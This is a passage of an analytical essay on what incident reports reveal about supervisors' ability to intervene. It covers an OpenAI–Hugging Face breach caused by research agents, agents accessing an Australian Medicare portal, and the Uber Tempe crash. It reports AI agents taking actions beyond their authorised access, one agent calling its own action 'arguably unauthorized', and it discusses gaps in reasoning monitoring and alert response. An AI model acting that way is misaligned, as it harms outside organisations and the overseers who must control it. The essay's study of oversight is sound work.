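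The agents' reasoning was also recorded. In its reasoning text, one agent described an action against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's monitoring of reasoning text had focused more on its internal coding agents than on research tests like these. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring, and claims that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and learning what to look for.

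People could not have read every event themselves. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Reading one every ten seconds would take about 47 hours, roughly as long as the breach lasted. Supervisors of so many agents need software to select the few events that matter, and they depend on how well it does this.

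An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A responder who believed the activity could not leave the test environment would have expected little damage from letting it run. That responder needed to know both that the agents were misbehaving and how far they could reach.

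OpenAI therefore now also expects teams that receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt more harmless tests, but responders no longer have to foresee the damage before they act. The company is also building tools to stop tests quickly across its systems, and specifying who may decide to pause them. These plans suggest that responders had lacked clear authority and some of the tools to intervene quickly, as well as information.

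In another incident, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company took longer to learn of this one, finding out in August, at least six weeks later. The dates alone don't show whether its monitoring failed to record the access or staff overlooked the record.

### The limits of incident reports

Investigators usually write such reports because something has gone badly wrong, so the reports can't show how often information helps. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On the fatal trip, about 19 minutes before the impact, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. This successful alert is in the public record only because the car later killed someone.

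Hindsight also makes the important warning easier to recognise. Suppose a security team receives 300 alerts in a month, and three of them justify stopping a test. Stopping a test after every alert would cause 297 unnecessary interruptions, but anyone who later reads about the three will wonder why the staff hesitated. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received and how many had been harmless. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

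Investigators also can't test what would have happened if the supervisor had known more. They can simulate it, as Volvo did, but the result depends on assumptions about the sensors and the pedestrian's path. Uber simulated the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in showing that their technology could have prevented the crash. Neither simulation shows how a distracted person would have responded to a different display.

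The quality of the evidence varies too. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. The public evidence in the Replit case is mainly the customer's posts and the company's reply. OpenAI investigated its own agents, with outside advisers, and the accounts of that incident changed as the companies learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several of these revisions and argues that they are acceptable as long as the companies date and explain them. Early reports may therefore be unreliable about what staff knew at a given moment, which matters most for judging a supervisor's decision.

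Incident reports are still useful for finding problems that experimenters might not think to create, such as a warning that one team knew about and another didn't. To learn how often information helps supervisors intervene successfully, researchers would also need records of successful interventions. Uber had started to collect such records. When an operator took over from the car, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds so the operator could record either a potentially hazardous situation or odd but harmless behaviour by the system. If researchers combined those entries with the videos and alerts from the preceding seconds, they could learn which takeovers followed a warning and which happened because the operator was already watching the road.
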